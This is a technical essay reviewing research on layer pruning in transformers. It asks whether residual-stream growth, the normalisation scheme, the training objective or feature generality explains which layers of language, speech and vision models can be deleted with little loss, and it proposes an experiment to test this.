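Real models differ from this simple case. Before training, all sublayers write vectors of about the same expected length. Csordás and colleagues note that training could make later outputs longer to match the stream's growth, but that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, discourages this. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's output relative to the stream stayed fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. Outputs in much of the first half also tended to cancel part of the stream,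 while those in the second half tended to reinforce it, so they were not at right angles to it.

#### The Curse of Depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that growth of the stream makes the deep layers of pre-norm models ineffective. A sublayer computes $h + f(\mathrm{LN}(h))$, where LN stands for layer normalisation. Its derivative is

$$I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(h)}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(h)}{\partial h}.$$

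The identity matrix $I$ comes from the stream passing straight through. Normalisation divides by the stream's standard deviation, $\sigma$, so the last factor shrinks roughly as $1/\sigma$. As the stream grows, the whole derivative approaches $I$, and the sublayer responds less to changes in its input. In Llama-2-7B, the measured derivatives were closer to $I$ in deeper layers.

To estimate the growth, they assume that the stream's values and the model's weights follow independent normal distributions with mean zero. They derive

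$$\sigma_\ell^2 = \sigma_1^2\;\Theta\!\left(\prod_{k=1}^{\ell-1}\left(1+\frac{1}{\sigma_k}\right)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". From this they conclude that the variance $\sigma^2$ grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If growth is exponential, the gradient reaching the first layer stays below a fixed limit however many layers the model has, which they take to mean that very deep layers do almost nothing.

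The formula only weakly supports exponential growth. If each layer multiplies the variance by exactly $1 + 1/\sigma$, then $\sigma^2$ becomes $\sigma^2 + \sigma$, which is almost $(\sigma + \tfrac{1}{2})^2$. So the standard deviation rises by about half a unit per layer, and the variance grows roughly with the square of depth. The independence assumption is also doubtful for trained models, given the cancelling and reinforcing outputs in Llama 3.1 70B.

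A layer whose derivative is close to the identity can still be useful. For example, a layer that added the same vector to every stream would have exactly the identity as its derivative, but the model could still depend on that vector. The theory explains why deep layers may respond weakly to earlier changes, which fits the results of Csordás and colleagues, but it does not show that removing those layers is harmless.

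Sun, Song and colleagues propose a remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. At layer 64, for example, the input is one eighth of its usual size. In their analysis, the upper limit on the variance then grows more slowly than quadratically with depth, instead of exponentially. Models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters reached a lower loss with this change.

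The improvement suggests that controlling the residual stream helps training, but a lower loss alone does not show that deep layers have become harder to remove. If all layers would otherwise contribute equally, the scaling would tend to shrink the later layers' outputs, so they would change the stream's direction even less. The benefit would then have to come from preventing the stream from growing faster or from changing what the layers learn.

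### Changing the normalisation

If growth of the residual stream makes late layers removable, normalising the stream should change the pattern. Sun, Song and colleagues first compared several pre-norm decoders with BERT-Large, a post-norm encoder, by deleting one layer at a time without fine-tuning. In the decoders, many layers beyond the eighteenth could be removed individually with little effect on MMLU scores. In BERT-Large, deleting deep layers substantially lowered accuracy on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, while deleting early layers had relatively little effect.

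BERT-Large differs from the decoders in many ways besides normalisation, and it was tested differently. The result also contrasts with that of Sajjad and colleagues, who found that BERT lost the least performance when its top layers were removed. They fine-tuned the model after removing layers, so the remaining layers could adapt to compensate for the missing ones.

A more controlled experiment used two Llama-style decoders with 130 million parameters that differed only in their normalisation. In the pre-norm model, deleting almost any layer after the first had little effect on performance on a set of easy science questions. In the post-norm model, deleting early layers did less harm than deleting deeper ones. Normalisation alone can therefore reverse the pattern. The cascade argument cannot be a sufficient explanation, because an early layer has as many layers after it in both models. However,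 the models were small and the experiment used only one test.

The case of equal contributions suggests why post-norm has this effect. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 1 gives a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$, which normalisation shrinks back to length 1. Each addition therefore turns the stream by 45 degrees, regardless of depth, and each normalisation shrinks all earlier contributions by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. After ten more additions, an early contribution is only 1/32 its original length.

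The same shrinking affects training. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, calculate that the gradient also shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ at each sublayer as it travels back along the stream, so the lowest layers of a deep post-norm model receive a very weak signal. Early layers in such a model may be removable because they have learned little. The small post-norm model fits this explanation, since after training its early layers turned the stream much less than its later ones.

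Mix-LN, a 2024 design by Li, Yin and Liu, uses post-norm in the lower layers and pre-norm in the upper ones. It is meant to make the upper layers contribute more than in a pure pre-norm model while still letting the lower ones train. The comparison of the two small models follows a design from the same work. However, Mix-LN is harder to train than pre-norm. When Chen and Wei raised the learning rate until training failed, the highest rate that worked for Mix-LN was about one ninth of the highest for pre-norm with 64 sublayers, and about one thirteenth with 512.

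#### Keel and very deep models

Chen and Wei's own design, Keel, is a form of post-norm that protects the existing stream from shrinking. It computes

$$h_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{LN}\bigl(\alpha h_\ell + f_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell))\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ equals the total number of sublayers. With 64 sublayers and equal contributions, each addition turns the stream by about 0.9 degrees, and the embedding keeps about 99% of its original length to the end. The stream neither grows with depth nor quickly loses what early layers wrote. (The first sublayers use a slightly different rule.)

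Chen and Wei trained a Keel model and a pre-norm model on the same 250 billion tokens, then deleted each layer in turn and measured the increase in perplexity. Removing one of the first few layers could raise perplexity above 10,000. After those layers, the increase grew with depth in both models. They found the same pattern in two existing 80-layer models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, using web text. Removing Keel's shallow layers raised perplexity more than removing those of the pre-norm model, which Chen and Wei take as a sign that Keel's were less redundant.

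Removing deeper layers does more harm in these models, which counts against a general rule that deeper layers are easier to remove, whether because of the cascade or the growth of the residual stream. Both may still affect how much harm removal does, but something outweighs them here. The pre-norm results also show that pre-norm alone does not make late layers dispensable.

The conflict with the Curse of Depth results may arise mainly because the studies used different measures. Sun, Song and colleagues tested their large decoders on MMLU, while Chen and Wei used perplexity. Su and colleagues used both measures on the same pruned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing deep layers worsened perplexity more than removing middle layers did, but hardly affected MMLU. If the second half of a model mainly refines the probabilities of the next token, as Csordás and colleagues suggest, removing it could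 make ordinary text much harder to predict without changing how the model ranks the four answer letters in MMLU.

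## Whether generality predicts tolerance of removal

Premise 3, that deleting a layer reduces performance more when more tasks use its features, links transfer tests to pruning. The simplest check is to compare how transfer and the performance loss from deletion vary with depth. The table shows the usual pattern in decoders.

| Position | Probes for new tasks | Deleting layers |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Low accuracy | Ruins the model's predictions |
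| Middle layers | Highest accuracy | Often does little harm to next-token prediction or multiple-choice scores, but can badly damage arithmetic |
| Last layer | Slightly lower accuracy than in the middle | Often does serious harm when the model has to generate text |

Removing a layer usually does the most damage at the start of the model, whereas the damage would peak in the middle if probe accuracy predicted it. For example, Garcia found that GPT-2 Medium kept 96.6% of its accuracy on six benchmarks without layer 5, counting from 0, but only 62.5% without layer 0. Removing layers from the end can be just as harmful. When Basu and colleagues removed four layers from the end of Mistral-7B, its perplexity rose to 62, and the same cut in a Qwen model gave a perplexity of 2,467.

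Some tasks are best probed outside the middle layers. *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training* (2020) found that probes for recognising names in text did best on the later layers of RoBERTa and related models, apart from the last layer. But when Sajjad and colleagues removed RoBERTa's top six layers and fine-tuned the rest, its performance fell only slightly. The tasks were different, but here too, removing the layers with the best probe scores did little harm.

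This mismatch is less damaging to premise 3 than it looks, because a probe uses everything the layers so far have written, while a deletion removes one layer's contribution. Suppose probes for a new task score 60, 72, 78, 80 and 79 on the stream after each of five layers. The stream transfers best after layer 4, but layer 4 added only 2 points, so the model would still have most of what the probe used without it. A middle layer can therefore have the best probe score and be removed with little harm, even if premise 3 is true.

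The last layer adds little that other tasks can use, yet most decoders need it. If "general" means transferable, this contradicts premise 3. If "general" means broadly used within the model, the last layer is among the most general, because every prediction depends on its output. That is consistent with premise 3 but contradicts premise 2. The generality argument therefore fails at the last layer on either meaning, and could at best apply to the layers before it.

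### Features that other layers can supply

Even for those layers, the harm from losing a feature depends on how much of it other layers can supply, as well as on how many tasks use it. In an invented example, ten tasks use a feature that layer A computes, and each would lose 1 point if the feature disappeared completely. Other layers can supply 90% of it, so deleting layer A lowers the total score by 10 × 0.1 = 1 point. Only two tasks use a feature that layer B computes, and each would also lose 1 point without it, but no other layer can supply any of it, so deleting layer B lowers the total by 2 points.

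In general, if $n$ tasks use a feature and other layers can supply a share $r$ of it, the loss is

$$n\,(1-r).$$

Deleting layer B causes a larger loss than deleting layer A, even though five times as many tasks use layer A. If other layers could supply half of each feature, the losses would be 5 points for A and 1 for B, and breadth of use would predict the order correctly. Deleting A causes the larger loss whenever $r$ for its feature is below 0.8 and B's feature stays irreplaceable. Breadth of use reliably predicts the loss from deletion only when replaceability is held fixed.

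How replaceable a layer is seems to vary with depth. In GPT-2 Medium, a middle layer can almost replace its neighbour, but the first two layers can't replace each other. Deleting a middle layer could therefore do little harm to performance, regardless of how many tasks use it.

Garcia tested whether removing more replaceable layers does less damage. For each of the 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium, he compared how much the predictions changed when one layer overwrote the other with the damage from removing whichever of the two layers mattered less. The rank correlation was −0.229, so one ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Garcia interprets this as evidence that removing more replaceable layers does less damage, but a negative correlation would ordinarily mean the opposite, unless one of the rankings runs in reverse. The pairs also come from only 24 layers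 and are not independent, so the result is less certain than its very small p-value suggests. Garcia attributes the weak correlation partly to the model, in which 98 of the pairs were already close to interchangeable.

### Models whose early layers can be removed

The generality argument would be weaker if some models tolerated losing their early layers better than losing their late ones. Researchers have reported this pattern in speech, text and image models.

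#### Whisper's speech encoder

The encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, turns a recording into vectors, which the decoder turns into text. In *Six Layers Less*, Aagaard and Detlefsen (2026) deleted each of the encoder's 32 layers in turn and measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Deleting the first or last layer was catastrophic, and the second layer was also sensitive to deletion. Among the remaining layers, those in the first half of the encoder tolerated deletion best.

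They then removed the six layers that had mattered least (5, 6, 7, 9, 11 and 12, counting from 0). The average error rate over Danish, English, German and French rose from 18.2% to 21.9%. They had picked the layers using the test recordings, so this result is probably somewhat optimistic. About half an hour of training the shortened encoder to imitate the original lowered the rate to 20.1%.

Deleting seven layers raised the error rate 2.6 times as much as deleting six, even when the seventh was the least damaging choice. When Aagaard and Detlefsen drew six layers at random from layers 1 to 15, the error rate rose by between 5 and 471 percentage points, depending on which layers they deleted. (Extra words can push the rate above 100%.) So the encoder can lose only certain early layers.

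The repair training used only English recordings, yet the Danish results improved most, from 32.1% to 27.3%. Aagaard and Detlefsen infer that the training restored features of sound rather than of one language. If so, the deleted layers had computed something that all four languages use, yet the encoder could do without them with only a modest loss in performance. Under Premise 3, removing such layers should cause a large loss.

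#### Diffusion language models

Unlike Llama and similar decoders, a diffusion language model starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the context on both sides. LLaDA-8B was trained this way from scratch. Dream-7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary decoder, and was then trained as a diffusion model.

In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) skipped the layers in each model that had the most similar input and output, but never two neighbouring layers. In LLaDA, these were mostly in the first 40 to 60% of the network. The table shows how much of its original score each model kept on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH-500) and two programming tests (HumanEval and MBPP) with six layers skipped and no repair.

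| Test | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B (base version) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94% | 22% | 6% |
| MATH-500 | 97% | 25% | 5% |
| HumanEval | 83% | 8% | 3% |
| MBPP | 93% | 14% | 5% |

LLaDA's tolerance is striking because pruned decoders usually do worst on written mathematics and programming. The rule for choosing layers also mattered. With six randomly chosen layers skipped, LLaDA kept 77% of its GSM8K score but only 36% of its HumanEval score. Goel and colleagues skipped a different set of layers in each model in the table. They did not skip the same early layers in Qwen2.5 or a matching set of late layers in LLaDA, so the table does not directly compare removing early layers with removing late ones.

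Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, compared early and late layers, though by setting individual weights to zero instead of deleting layers. They removed half of all the weights from LLaDA-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have almost the same architecture, taking slightly more from one end of the network than from the other. Compared with taking more from the late layers, taking more from the early layers gave 8.4% higher accuracy in LLaDA and 8.4% lower accuracy in Llama. However, when 70% of the weights were removed, LLaDA did better on question answering if more came from the late layers.

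In a smaller experiment, Conzelmann and colleagues isolated the effect of the training objective. They trained two models with 160 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, an ordinary decoder that predicts the next token and a diffusion model that fills in masked ones. The diffusion model performed best when its early layers were pruned more heavily, while the decoder generally performed best when its later layers were. The diffusion model's early layers were also more alike than its late ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 compared with 0.79, while the decoder's figures were nearly equal, at 0.82 and 0.83. The training objective alone can therefore reverse which end of a transformer tolerates compression better.

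A model's starting weights also matter. Dream was initialized from Qwen2.5, and both teams found that the similarity between its layers still closely follows the pattern in Qwen2.5, despite its diffusion training. This is consistent with Dream's poor tolerance of skipped layers.

Undertraining does not explain why some of LLaDA's early layers can be removed. Conzelmann and colleagues estimated how strongly each layer had been trained from the spread of the eigenvalues of its weights, and the early layers appeared to be overtrained. They also found that one dimension of the residual stream has an extremely large value at every token throughout the first half of the model. Setting that value to zero cut accuracy on a small set of GSM8K problems from 83% to 0%. Because the value stays the same from layer to layer, it also raises the cosine similarity between layers, which accounts for part of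 their apparent redundancy. But the skipping experiment shows that LLaDA can do without several of these layers, perhaps because the residual stream carries the value past them.

LLaDA is a counterexample to the conclusion of the generality argument, but it is a counterexample to premise 3 only if its early features are also general, which neither team tested. Goel and colleagues call the early representations "global" because they draw on the whole sequence rather than mainly on the latest tokens, but a feature can draw on the whole sequence and still be useless for a new task.

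#### The VGGT family

VGGT and its successors π³ and VGGT-Ω estimate camera positions and 3D shape from several photographs of a scene. A pretrained image encoder processes each photograph, then a stack of 36 or 48 layers, called the aggregator, combines the results. In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) deleted every run of consecutive layers from the three aggregators, 3,018 in all, and measured errors in camera position and shape on four datasets.

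All three models had a wide removable region early in the aggregator and a narrower one late in it. Deleting runs of layers that included those in between did more harm. The pattern was similar for indoor and outdoor scenes and for both kinds of error. With linear maps used to repair the model, VGGT-Ω could lose 18 of its 48 aggregator layers while its average error in camera position rose only from 0.31 to 0.33 metres. The original VGGT was less tolerant, and its error rose from 0.90 to 1.12 metres after it lost 10 of 48 layers.

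When Zhang and colleagues deleted two separate runs of layers, the total damage was close to the sum of the damage from deleting each run alone, as it is for widely separated layers in language models. They say the origin of the two regions is unclear, and list the architecture, the geometric training objective, the pretrained image features and the course of training as possible causes.

#### Vision transformers

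Image classifiers differ in which layers tolerate removal. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, took several pretrained models and removed the layers whose input and output were most similar. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for three of these models after removal, without any repair. Layer numbers start from 0.

| Model | Layers | Layers that changed the stream least | Intact accuracy | Accuracy without about a third of the layers |
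|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 12 | 6 to 8 | 80.3% | 3.3% |
| DeiT-Base | 12 | 2 and 3 | 81.8% | 72.2% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 40 | 2 to 8 | 86.5% | 81.1% |

ViT-Base and DeiT-Base have the same architecture and differ only in training, yet one collapsed and the other lost about 10 points. In a fourth model, the 24-layer SwinV2-Base, late layers (15 to 19) changed the residual stream least.

DINOv2 seems to be another model with removable early layers. When Viespoli and Nanni removed eight layers, including layers 2 to 8, accuracy fell by less than 1 point. But its early layers may not be special, because DINOv2 can apparently lose layers at most depths. In a separate test on five other datasets, with a newly trained classifier for each, removing eight random layers did not do significantly worse than removing the eight most similar ones.

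Comparing DINOv2 with DINOv3 suggests that a model can have transferable features without tolerating the removal of layers. Both models were trained on unlabelled images and provide features for many tasks. Viespoli and Nanni froze the pruned models, trained a linear classifier for each of 12 datasets, and averaged the accuracy. DINOv2 scored 82.0% both intact and without eight of its 40 layers. DINOv3 fell from 84.9% to 77.2% without four of its 24 layers, and to 57.1% without eight. Viespoli and Nanni suggest that DINOv3 has little spare capacity because it was trained to imitate a much larger model, but they tested only one such model. This also compares whole models rather than layers, so it can't show which layers' features transfer.

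### Whether earlier processing explains the exceptions

Supporters of the generality argument could reply that some of these early layers are effectively middle layers. If another component has already computed the low-level features, the argument would not imply that the first transformer layers after it are essential.

This reply works well for VGGT because its image encoder is itself a deep transformer. If the encoder has 24 layers, for example, the tenth layer of a 48-layer aggregator is the 34th of 72, close to the middle of the whole network. The aggregator's removable early layers then resemble the removable middle layers of a language model.

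The reply is weaker for Whisper because the two convolutional layers that process the sound before the encoder's first transformer layer are small compared with the 32 transformer layers that follow. One could instead say that the first few transformer layers compute the general features, since the first two are among the hardest to remove and the removable ones start at layer 5.

LLaDA and DINOv2 have no separate encoder. LLaDA starts from token embeddings, as Llama does, and DINOv2 starts from linear projections of image patches. The controlled pair of small models differs only in the training objective.

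One could still argue that the general features in these models come from the very first layer, which in DINOv2 changes the direction of the stream more than any other layer does. But this claim is much narrower than the original. If "early" means one layer in some models and several in others, depth doesn't identify the general layers, and anyone pruning a model has to measure where they are.

### Testing the same layers both ways

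No published study appears to have correlated the transferability of a language model's layers with the performance lost when each is removed. Tamkin and colleagues came closest when they reset BERT's layers. The residual connections let the model learn to ignore a reset layer, so resetting a layer resembles deleting it and then training the model further. Tamkin and colleagues preferred resetting to deletion because it keeps the network the same size.

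Linear probes on BERT's first six layers scored close to chance on all three tasks tested (sentiment, grammatical acceptability and QNLI, a question–answer matching task). But keeping those layers' pretrained weights and resetting the rest gave much better results than resetting every layer. Probe scores better predicted which pretrained weights were useful to keep when only 500 training examples were available, perhaps because so little fine-tuning leaves the model close to its pretrained state.

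The most useful layers also depended on the task. With 5,000 training examples, nearly all the benefit for QNLI came from the first four layers, while performance on sentiment analysis fell most when the middle layers were reset. Early layers were more useful overall, as expected if they encode more general features.

The QNLI result shows that resetting layers can have a very different effect from deleting them. On the same task, Sajjad and colleagues could delete only one layer from BERT without too large a loss in performance. If the pretrained weights in the upper layers contribute so little, performance may depend more on having the extra layers than on what those layers learned in pretraining. The two studies used different amounts of training data, which could also explain the difference.

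The order of the layers also mattered. When Tamkin and colleagues shuffled BERT's pretrained layers before fine-tuning, accuracy was on average not much better than with random weights. So a layer's value depends on the layers around it, and probing that layer alone can't measure that dependence.

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned a convolutional network trained on ImageNet on chest X-rays. The first layer's features stayed fairly similar to the original ones, with a similarity score of 0.62, while the last group of layers scored only 0.05. This suggests that the early features were general enough for the X-ray task to reuse. However, the later layers were more sensitive to changes in their weights.

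Neyshabur and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a sign that the later features are specialised. This is the opposite of the generality argument, in which damage is greatest where features are general. However, changing a layer's weights differs from deleting the layer, because altered weights can produce misleading output, while deletion removes the layer's contribution. The result is therefore a reason not to infer generality from fragility, but it does not refute premise 3.

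A direct test on language models could work as follows.

1. For each layer, train probes for several dozen varied tasks on the stream before and after it. The average gain in accuracy estimates how much transferable information that layer adds, rather than how much has accumulated.
2. Delete each layer without repair and measure the loss on the same tasks, using different examples.
3. Estimate how well other layers could supply what the deleted layer writes, for instance by fitting a linear map from their outputs to its output.
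4. Repeat the second step with mean ablation instead of deletion, and compare the damage. This helps to separate the loss of a feature from the effect of unfamiliar input, much as the control of Yosinski and colleagues separates specificity from broken co-adaptation.

Premise 3 predicts that, among layers at similar depths and with similar replaceability, deleting those that add more transferable information harms performance more. The analysis should leave out the first and last layers, because two extreme points alone could create a correlation. It would also need many models. Even if a model's 30 layers were independent, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and neighbouring layers are not independent.

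The sharpest test would use pairs of models like the two that Conzelmann and colleagues trained, which have the same architecture and training data but whose tolerance of compression changes with depth in opposite directions. If generality determines tolerance, the early layers of the diffusion model should add less transferable information than those of the ordinary decoder. If the early layers of both models add about the same amount of transferable information, the difference in tolerance must have another cause.
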